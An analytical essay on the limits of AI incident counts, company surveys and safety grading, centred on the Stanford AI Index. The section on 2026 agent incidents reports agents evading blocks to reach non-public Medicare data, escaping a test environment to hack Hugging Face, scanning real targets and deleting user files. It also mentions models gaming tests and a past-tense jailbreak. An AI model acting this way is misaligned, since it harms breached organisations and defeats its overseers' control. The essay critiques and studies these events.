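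AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) describes the AIAAIC repository as covering broader effects such as job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. A controversy needn't involve a specific harmful event, so the repository has more entries for a given year than the AI Incident Database. It had 260 for 2021, while Stanford HAI writes that the AI Incident Database's annual count stayed under 100 until 2022.

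After the change, the staff redrew the whole series with the new data, so the published chart has no break. The trend looked similar. The 2023 edition reported 26 times as many cases in 2021 as in 2012, and the 2024 edition reported a more than twentyfold rise since 2013. But somebody who copied the latest figure from each edition would conclude that incidents fell by half between 2021 and 2023.

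Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) reprints the Index's newer series, which comes from the AI Incident Database and has no category for controversies. The title still uses the label from the Index's earlier source.

The revisions matter more for the growth rate. The 2024 edition gave 123 incidents for 2023, but a year later the figure was 149, or 21% higher, because editors had since added 26 incidents from that year. The first figure for any year is therefore likely to be too low.

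The 56.4% rise reported for 2024 probably understated the growth, because it compared a new, incomplete count with an older one that database editors had spent an extra year adding to. Stanford HAI doesn't seem to have made the same comparison in 2026. The 2026 edition gives 233 incidents for 2024, the same number as the previous edition. The editors almost certainly added some 2024 cases in the meantime, so Stanford HAI probably reused the old figure.

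Comparing the first figure published for each year treats all three years alike. On that basis, incidents rose by 89% in 2024 (from 123 to 233) and by 55% in 2025 (from 233 to 362). The growth rate fell considerably, but a reader of the two editions would see rises of 56% and 55% and think it had been steady.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating frontier AI, joins the figures into one series, from 149 incidents in 2023 to 233 and then 362, and states that documented incidents have more than doubled since 2023. That is true on any version of the figures. The paper also treats the increase as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety, which the count can't establish.

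### Why the count is rising

The number of recorded incidents depends on four things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harmful events per use × share of those events in the press × share of press cases that reach the database

If each of these factors grew by 12% in a year, the incident count would rise by 57%, close to the rise that the Index reported for each of the last two years. Only the second factor measures whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use, and the count could rise even while that factor fell.

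Reuel attributed the rise in 2024 to wider use of AI and greater public awareness, which probably also led people to report more cases. Atherton told Booth that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny, but that journalists cover only some incidents and people submit only some of those to the database. In a round-up of cases from early 2026, editors at the AI Incident Database likewise link the many deepfake scams among their new entries to how prominent such scams are in the news.

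Nobody seems to have published either series adjusted for how much people use AI. Operators of driverless cars can make this adjustment because they can count miles as well as crashes. Companies that run chatbots and image generators have usage figures but rarely publish them in a comparable form. The adjustment could easily reverse the trend. If use had doubled in 2025 while recorded incidents rose by 55%, incidents per use would have fallen by 22%.

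The closest thing to an adjusted incident count is one that accounts for press attention. The OECD writes on the monitor's front page that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news", even though their number has grown. This suggests that much of the rise in the monitor's count comes from growth in AI coverage. The falling share is weak evidence that AI has become safer, because AI news also includes share prices, product launches and politics, and more coverage of any of these would lower the share.

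There has been more work on sorting incidents by type and severity. Booth describes a tool by Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech and colleagues, in which a language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and classifies each incident by kind of harm and severity. The researchers have not fully validated it. Its results suggest that the rise is uneven:

- Cases of malicious use, especially scams and disinformation campaigns, grew about eightfold from 2022.
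- Cases arising from how people interact with AI, including delusions that chatbots encouraged, also increased.
- Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025.

Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. In many of the deepfake cases the AI did what its user wanted, so the causes of the rise differ between kinds of incident. Better image and video generators have probably made fraud easier, which is a real increase in danger, but it is little evidence of whether cars or hiring software have become safer.

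The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the monitor's coverage into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage is growing for some, intermittent for others and declining for the rest. These are shares of media coverage, so a theme can decline simply because journalists have become more interested in another.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Several cases in 2026 tested how well the databases handle AI agents that do things nobody asked for. The public often learned of these cases late, and mainly from the developer. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

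On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around repeated blocks and entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. It read files and wrote some to an internal server, though Australian officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. The government didn't find out until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

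The AI Incident Database lists the breach as Incident 1707, with five reports. Its incident number is higher than those of several cases from July and August, which is consistent with editors creating the entry only after the disclosure. They dated it to June, as their rules require. The OECD monitor doesn't appear to have an entry for the breach, though one could exist under an unexpected title.

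The July attack on Hugging Face became public much sooner, largely because the company noticed it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion within days, on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. The AI Incident Database lists the case as a single incident, *OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, which by late 2026 had 12 reports and a timeline running to the end of September.

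Seven entries in the OECD monitor cover the same attack on Hugging Face. The first, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), has the date of OpenAI's statement, and the last is from 6 September. Some entries add new information. For example, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) names a second company whose customer lost control of an account, and *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) describes agents posting more than 18,000 messages on a programming site.

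Under the OECD's methodology, the monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. A big story that develops over weeks can therefore count several times. Each summary also dates from when its entry was made, so the summaries differ on basic facts. One describes a single agent, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) describes two models, and the September entry describes thousands of agents.

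| Case | When it happened | How it came out | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics service | June | OpenAI told the government in September | One entry | None found |
| Hugging Face | July | The victim disclosed it within days | One entry | Seven entries |
| GPT-5.6 deleting users' files | By July | The users reported it | At least two entries | One entry covering several users |

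The AI Incident Database did better on these cases. It recorded the Medicare breach and counted the Hugging Face attack once. It also covers less famous episodes. In Incident 1629, an Anthropic research model failed to reach its fictional target in a hacking test and scanned about 9,000 real targets. It broke into a real company's application and stopped after identifying the company as real. Another entry covers agents that took unsanctioned actions during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

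All these episodes began inside companies or testing programmes, where no journalist could have seen them. Even the developer may be slow to notice. According to a Washington Post story linked from the Hugging Face entry, OpenAI's staff took weeks to realise how their models had begun behaving in hacking tests that spring. Some laws now require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but Booth notes that they cover only the most serious cases.

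Late disclosure also affects the Index. Each edition appears in April, so if an agent did damage in November and its developer disclosed it the following June, the first published total for the year of the damage would omit the case. The next edition would include it if the staff revised the earlier figure. The total of 362 incidents for 2025 may be missing such cases.

### What companies report in surveys

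Asking companies directly should find incidents that never reach the press. In a joint survey, McKinsey and the Index asked business leaders whether their organisation had experienced an AI incident, as defined by the OECD, in the past year. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% said yes. The survey has no responses from China.

Stanford HAI nevertheless reports an increase in the number of incidents, because the firms that had any gave different answers about how many.

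| Incidents in the past year | Affected firms, 2024 | Affected firms, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 42% | 29% |
| 3–5 | 30% | 50% |
| 6–9 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 or more | 11% | 8% |
| Unknown | 5% | 0% |

The rise from 30% to 50% is based on very few firms. The 2024 survey had 759 respondents, and 8% of that is about 61. With a random sample of that size, a result of 30% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 41%.

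The 2026 chapter doesn't give the number of respondents for 2025, but the percentages limit the possibilities. Affected firms also rated how well they had handled their incidents, and each percentage in both sets of answers must correspond to a whole number of firms. For 2024, the only total number of affected firms near 61 that fits both sets is 64. For 2025, the smallest totals that fit are 38 and 62, which would imply roughly 475 or 775 respondents overall. This assumes that the same firms answered both questions, and larger totals are also possible.

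If the total was 38, then 19 firms had three to five incidents in 2025, the same number as in 2024, and the share would have risen only because fewer firms were in the group. If the total was 62, the number rose from 19 to 31. In either case, the margin of error on the 20-point change is between 17 and 19 points, so the change only just exceeds what chance could produce. These margins also assume random sampling, but business leaders who agree to answer a consultancy's questions aren't a random sample.

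The average number of incidents per affected firm hardly changed, from 4.3 in 2024 to 4.4 in 2025, if we take the middle of each range and count "10 or more" as 12. More firms were in the 3–5 range, but fewer had ten or more. The share of affected firms was also unchanged, so the survey is poor evidence that incidents at companies increased.

The decline in how firms rate their own response to incidents is somewhat better supported. The share of affected firms that called their response excellent or good fell from 67% in 2024 to 42% in 2025. This 25-point drop is larger than its margin of error, which is at most 20 points. It could mean that firms handled incidents worse, that the incidents were harder, or that managers had become more realistic.

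In 2025, 25% of respondents said that their responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, although only 8% reported any in the past year. The policies may have stopped problems that firms used to have, or respondents may have credited them with preventing incidents that were never likely.

#### The Accenture survey

The 2025 edition also included a survey by Stanford researchers and the consultancy Accenture. Of the organisations that answered, 56% reported adversarial attacks on their AI systems, 55% privacy violations, 51% unintended decisions, 47% model bias and 46% performance failures. If these are shares of all respondents, as Reuel's text implies, at least 56% of organisations had experienced an incident, seven times McKinsey's figure.

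| | McKinsey, 2024 | Accenture, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 759 | 1,500 |
| Size of organisation | Includes firms with revenue below $100 million | Revenue of at least $500 million |
| Period | Past year | Past two years |
| Results | 8% had an incident | 46% to 56% for each of five types |

The longer period explains only a small part of the gap. If 8% of firms had an incident each year, and firms affected in one year were no more likely than others to be affected in the next, about 15% would have had one over two years. Larger companies use more AI systems and probably have more incidents, but that is unlikely to explain the rest.

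The wording of the questions probably matters most. McKinsey's respondents had to decide whether anything at their company met a formal definition involving injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or damage to property, communities or the environment. Accenture's results are for named types of problem, several of which need not harm anybody. A company can truthfully report bias that it found in a model before using it, or an attack that it fended off. A list also reminds people of problems they wouldn't have thought to call incidents.

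It is also possible that the Accenture percentages cover only organisations that had experienced an incident. The chart's title, which refers to types of incidents that organisations reported, fits that reading too. If so, the figures show which problems were most common among affected firms and can't be compared with McKinsey's 8%.

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), which Reuel co-wrote, explains the survey's method and covers its first round of 1,000 organisations. The survey was mainly meant to measure how mature companies' responsible AI practices were, so incidents were a side question. The 2026 edition doesn't include a new round, so no trend is available for Accenture's incident figures.

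Accenture and McKinsey both sell advice on the subject of their surveys. A high incident rate helps a firm sell protection, so Accenture's numbers call for extra caution, while McKinsey's 8% does little to help it sell advice. Commercial interest may have influenced the firms' choice of questions more than their results. Both asked managers about policies, investment and obstacles, which a consultancy can help with, and neither asked the people whom a company's AI might have harmed.

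## What a yearly statistical report can show about safety

The AI Index comes out once a year, takes most of its safety data from other organisations, and has readers ranging from government ministers to newspaper reporters. All three affect what it can show about safety. The first limit is how quickly its figures go out of date.

### What had changed by December 2026

Most of the models in the April 2026 table of reported safety tests date from late 2025. By April, the developers of several had released newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Stanford HAI includes in a chart of hallucination rates two pages later.

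By December, at least six of the seven developers had newer models. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, tested four of them in July for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Gray Swan, the security company that tracks cheating by agents, tested later versions in December.

| Developer | AI Index table, April 2026 | FAR.AI's tests, July 2026 | Gray Swan's tests, December 2026 |
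|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 Neon |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.7 |

*AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that DeepSeek had released V4 and Meta had released Muse Spark 1.1.

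Some decisions about models now happen too fast for a yearly report to follow. The US government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed what it could do, and the public release followed on 9 July. Officials making such decisions need results for the specific model they are assessing. Yearly reports are also too slow to keep up with incidents. Members of Congress were already demanding action in August, when *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported new details of how OpenAI's agents had worked together before the attack on Hugging Face, but the Index's first incident count for 2026 isn't due until spring 2027.

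Scores and rankings go out of date fastest. On AA-Omniscience, the lowest hallucination rate in the April edition was 22%, and by October the lowest on a revised version of the test was 4%. Findings about companies' practices stay current longer. The reporting gap appeared in three editions in a row, even though the models and most of the tests changed, and developers still have not agreed on one set of safety tests.

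General findings about how models fail can also remain true. The April edition reported that models' defences weaken under deliberate attack. FAR.AI later estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model's reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. The general finding was still right in July, but a customer choosing between those four models needed the newer test results.

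Stanford HAI could shorten the delay for some of its figures. It maintains an online tool that compares AI in 36 countries, which it planned to update by the end of 2026, months after the report came out. Updating a table of 63 ticks and blanks would take much less work.

### Effort, disclosure and results

The chapter's measures fall into three kinds, which are easy to confuse because they all appear as charts under the heading of responsible AI.

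| Kind of measure | What it captures | Examples in the 2026 chapter | What could improve the figure without making AI safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | What people do about safety | Research papers, company policies, government safety institutes | Bigger conferences, or policies that staff ignore |
| Disclosure | What developers tell outsiders | The table of reported tests, the Foundation Model Transparency Index | A law that requires longer documents |
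| Results | How models behave and what harm follows | HELM Safety, hallucination rates, incidents | Training models to pass the test, or less press coverage of harm |

The company survey shows that businesses can put more effort into responsible AI without getting better results. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%, and the number of jobs in AI governance grew by 17%. The average maturity of companies' practices rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, where level 2 means that a company is still building the practices into its work. Yet 8% of companies had an AI incident in each year, and those affected thought they had handled their incidents worse in 2025.

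The survey can't distinguish between several explanations. The policies could be failing, or they could be too new to have had much effect. They could also be working, if the companies used AI far more in 2025 and would otherwise have had more incidents. Some companies may also have written policies because they had already had trouble with AI.

Growth in AI use can hide the benefit of safety work. If better safeguards halve the chance that an agent damages something in a day's work, but companies run three times as many agents, total damage still rises by half. Whether this counts as progress depends on whether the reader is interested in the quality of the safeguards or the amount of harm.

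A company's safety disclosure can also move in the opposite direction from its models' behaviour. xAI published more safety results for Grok 4.1 than the Index recorded, and one of them showed the model lying more often than Grok 4. OpenAI went from six ticks per model in the 2025 table to one in 2026, but its own monitoring found much less deception in GPT-5.2's conversations than in GPT-5.1's. Disclosure is worth tracking because customers benefit when a company publishes a bad result.

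Measures of effort are more informative when they are low. A company may ignore its own excellent policy, but one that never tests for a danger has no basis for saying its model is free of that danger. Similarly, a rising count of research papers proves little, but a complete absence of papers on some danger would be worrying.

Safety test results depend on which behaviour the tester picks. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst on Gray Swan's tracker. But the two worst models on the tracker's cheating test were closed models from Google and xAI.

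### An expert review of the evidence

Two other recurring publications cover how well developers test their models for safety, a question close to the Index's reporting table. The first comes from an international group that governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, which has a team of more than 30 writers. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to comment on the draft, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also reviewed it. The writers keep control of the text and don't recommend policies.

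Their main finding on testing is an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards. Bengio and colleagues give three reasons:

- Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are named for. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can often find the right answer through a shortcut.
- Good scores can coexist with bad behaviour in use. In one study, researchers trained models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same.
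- Testers can't foresee every way a model will fail. Putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get around some safeguards.

Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

This finding weakens an assumption behind the Index's table, that test scores predict how models behave. Stanford HAI treats shared benchmarks as the way to make developers comparable, and they would help. But if test scores predict behaviour poorly, readers still couldn't be sure which models are safe to use, even if all 63 cells were filled.

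Bengio and colleagues are also cautious about companies' promises. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage risks as their models become more capable. There is little evidence yet on whether the frameworks work. Few outsiders have checked whether companies follow them, no standard audit exists, and most frameworks lack the numerical risk limits common in aviation or nuclear power.

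The review's main weakness is that it doesn't assess individual companies. Readers learn that testing is unreliable in general but not which companies do it best, and the review has no score to track from year to year. Its scope is also narrower than the Index's. The review's 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition covered.

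The review also goes out of date. It came out in February 2026 and draws on evidence published before December 2025. It states that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control, which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In July, agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment, but this didn't meet the definition because OpenAI regained control. Even so, anyone relying on the review's statement now has reason to check it against what happened in the summer.

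The review is also not fully independent of the AI Index. Nestor Maslej, who edited earlier editions of the Index and remains an affiliated researcher, was one of the review's core writers. Rishi Bommasani contributed to both the review and the 2026 responsible AI chapter. Raymond Perrault and James Manyika, who sit on the Index's steering committee, were informal reviewers. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes agreement between the two publications weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones would be.

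### Grades for companies

The second publication grades companies by name. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions since November 2024. The latest, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies. Up to 3 June, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a questionnaire. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. The institute averaged each company's grades within each area, then averaged the results across areas.

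No company got more than a C+ overall. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Risk assessment, the area closest to the AI Index's reporting table, has six indicators, including which dangerous abilities a company tests for, how hard it tries to bring them out, and whether outsiders test the model before release. The two measures have little in common for the seven developers in both publications.

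| Developer | Listed safety tests reported, AI Index, April 2026 | Risk assessment grade, AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 1 | C+ |
| Google | 0 | C+ |
| Meta | 0 | D+ |
| xAI | 0 | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0 | F |
| Mistral AI | 1 | F |

OpenAI has a single tick, yet the reviewers ranked it first in this area because it tests for a wide range of risks and uses various outside testers. Correcting the AI Index's mistakes makes the mismatch worse, because xAI then has as many ticks as Anthropic. The comparison suggests that the number of ticks is a poor guide to how seriously a developer tests, although the grades partly concern newer models and expert opinion can be wrong.

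The reviewers found serious faults even at the leading companies. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, although Anthropic had run one for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after many of its staff had been using the model for some time.

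The institute also looked at what safety frameworks contain. Five of the nine companies had published and updated one, but four of the five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) made this its main story. A simple count of frameworks would look like progress, and the AI Index has no measure that would have shown the changes to the pledges.

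The main weakness of the grades is that outsiders can't reproduce them. Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. With so few reviewers, Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud (0.88 to 0.87) is too small to be meaningful. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are true.

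Cooperation with the institute may also affect the ranking. The five companies that answered its questionnaire hold the top five places. Answering gives the reviewers more evidence and itself counts as an indicator, though companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer. xAI answered in earlier editions but not in this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could reasonably oppose that ban and still test its models well.

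The overall grade also mixes effort, disclosure and results. Only one of the six areas, current harms, is mainly about how models behave, so results make up about a sixth of the total. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warned business readers that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs. The current harms benchmarks include HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, which the AI Index has also used. If the two publications agree about a model's behaviour, they may just be relying on the same tests.

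The institute kept all but two of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, so readers can compare a company's grades over time with some confidence. Such comparisons are harder in Stanford HAI's responsible AI chapter, where the benchmark lists, the hallucination test and the transparency scores have all changed between editions.

### How a finding loses its caveats

Stanford HAI states on its web page for the *AI Index* that the project's mission is to give unbiased and rigorously vetted data to policymakers, researchers, journalists, executives and the general public. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI listed *The New York Times*, Bloomberg and *The Guardian* among the outlets that had cited the project, and Accenture, IBM, Wells Fargo and Fidelity among the companies its staff had briefed.

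Few of these readers are likely to reach page 134 of the 2026 volume, which has the main caveat about the reporting gap. Stanford HAI writes there that the gap "persists", but that empty cells don't necessarily mean neglect. The highlights at the start of the chapter omit this caveat, as does the web page that reprints them. The takeaway at the front of the volume omits it too, and describes reporting as "spotty" under a heading that describes safety benchmarks as "lagging".

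AI News made the finding stronger when it reported in April that the gap between what models can do and how rigorously anyone evaluates them for harm had widened. The chapter's claim is weaker, and its two tables support different answers depending on whether one subtracts the shares of ticked cells or divides them. The word "widened" may have come from Stanford HAI, whose web page introducing the edition makes a much broader claim, that there is "a widening gap" between what AI can do and how ready people are to manage it.

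The takeaway on the incident count drops caveats in the same way. The chapter mentions that the count is biased towards English-language media, and a footnote adds that figures for past years keep changing. The takeaway keeps only the word "documented", and the heading above it has just "incidents rising sharply".

Caveats can make it into press coverage when a reporter asks about them. In 2024, Maslej admitted to Axios that nobody knew why developers had chosen different tests. Readers could learn more about the limits of the finding from that admission than they can from the front of the 2026 volume.

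The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the UK government publishes, also reprints an AI Index figure with some care, though the figure isn't about safety. The figure breaks down notable AI models released in 2024 by country, and the caption explains what makes a model "notable" and that the research group Epoch AI made the selection. However, the shares given for the United States (64.5%), China (24.2%) and the rest of the world (12.3%) add up to 101%.

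### Criticism and the case for the format

In an early criticism of the Index, Mind Matters (2020), a site run by the Discovery Institute, an American think tank, argued that success at chess, Go or the quiz show *Jeopardy!* is weak evidence of ability at harder real-world tasks such as medicine and driving. Its main example was IBM's Watson, which won at *Jeopardy!* and then failed in health care. Another example, driverless cars, is out of date, because driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. But Bengio and colleagues now describe a similar general problem, which they call the evaluation gap.

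Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index Report warns in its introduction that measurements of AI are increasingly difficult to rely on, and its co-chairs write that independent testing doesn't always confirm what developers report. The report also notes that robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks in a software simulation but only 12% of real household tasks. The responsible AI chapter has no similar comparison between a model's safety scores and its record in use.

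The best argument for a yearly statistical report is that its errors are easy to find. Stanford HAI prints its tables in full and releases the data behind its charts, so an outsider can discover that Grok 4.1's column is missing three ticks, or that conferences grew faster than the number of responsible AI papers. Nobody can check the AI Safety Index's grades this way, and checking a long literature review takes an expert.

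Stanford HAI also acknowledges gaps in the data, at least in the body of the report. The responsible AI chapter says that no standardised data exists for tracking fairness, privacy and explainability over time. Reporting such a gap every year can help a government or foundation decide what to fund, and a single academic paper on the same gap would get far less attention.

Repeating a measure each year also helps, but only if the measure stays the same or the staff explain how it changed. The reporting gap has appeared in three editions, so it is more than a quirk of one year's models. However, the apparent drop from 17 ticks to 5 came largely from which models the staff chose and which results they missed. A short note beside each chart on changes since the last edition would prevent many of these misreadings.

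The Index could also make predictions and grade them later, as Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, describes doing each year in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026). The responsible AI chapter makes no predictions. Its staff could say in advance how many developers they expect to report a given test, and what result would change their minds about the reporting gap. Readers could then judge the following year's table against those predictions rather than its headline.
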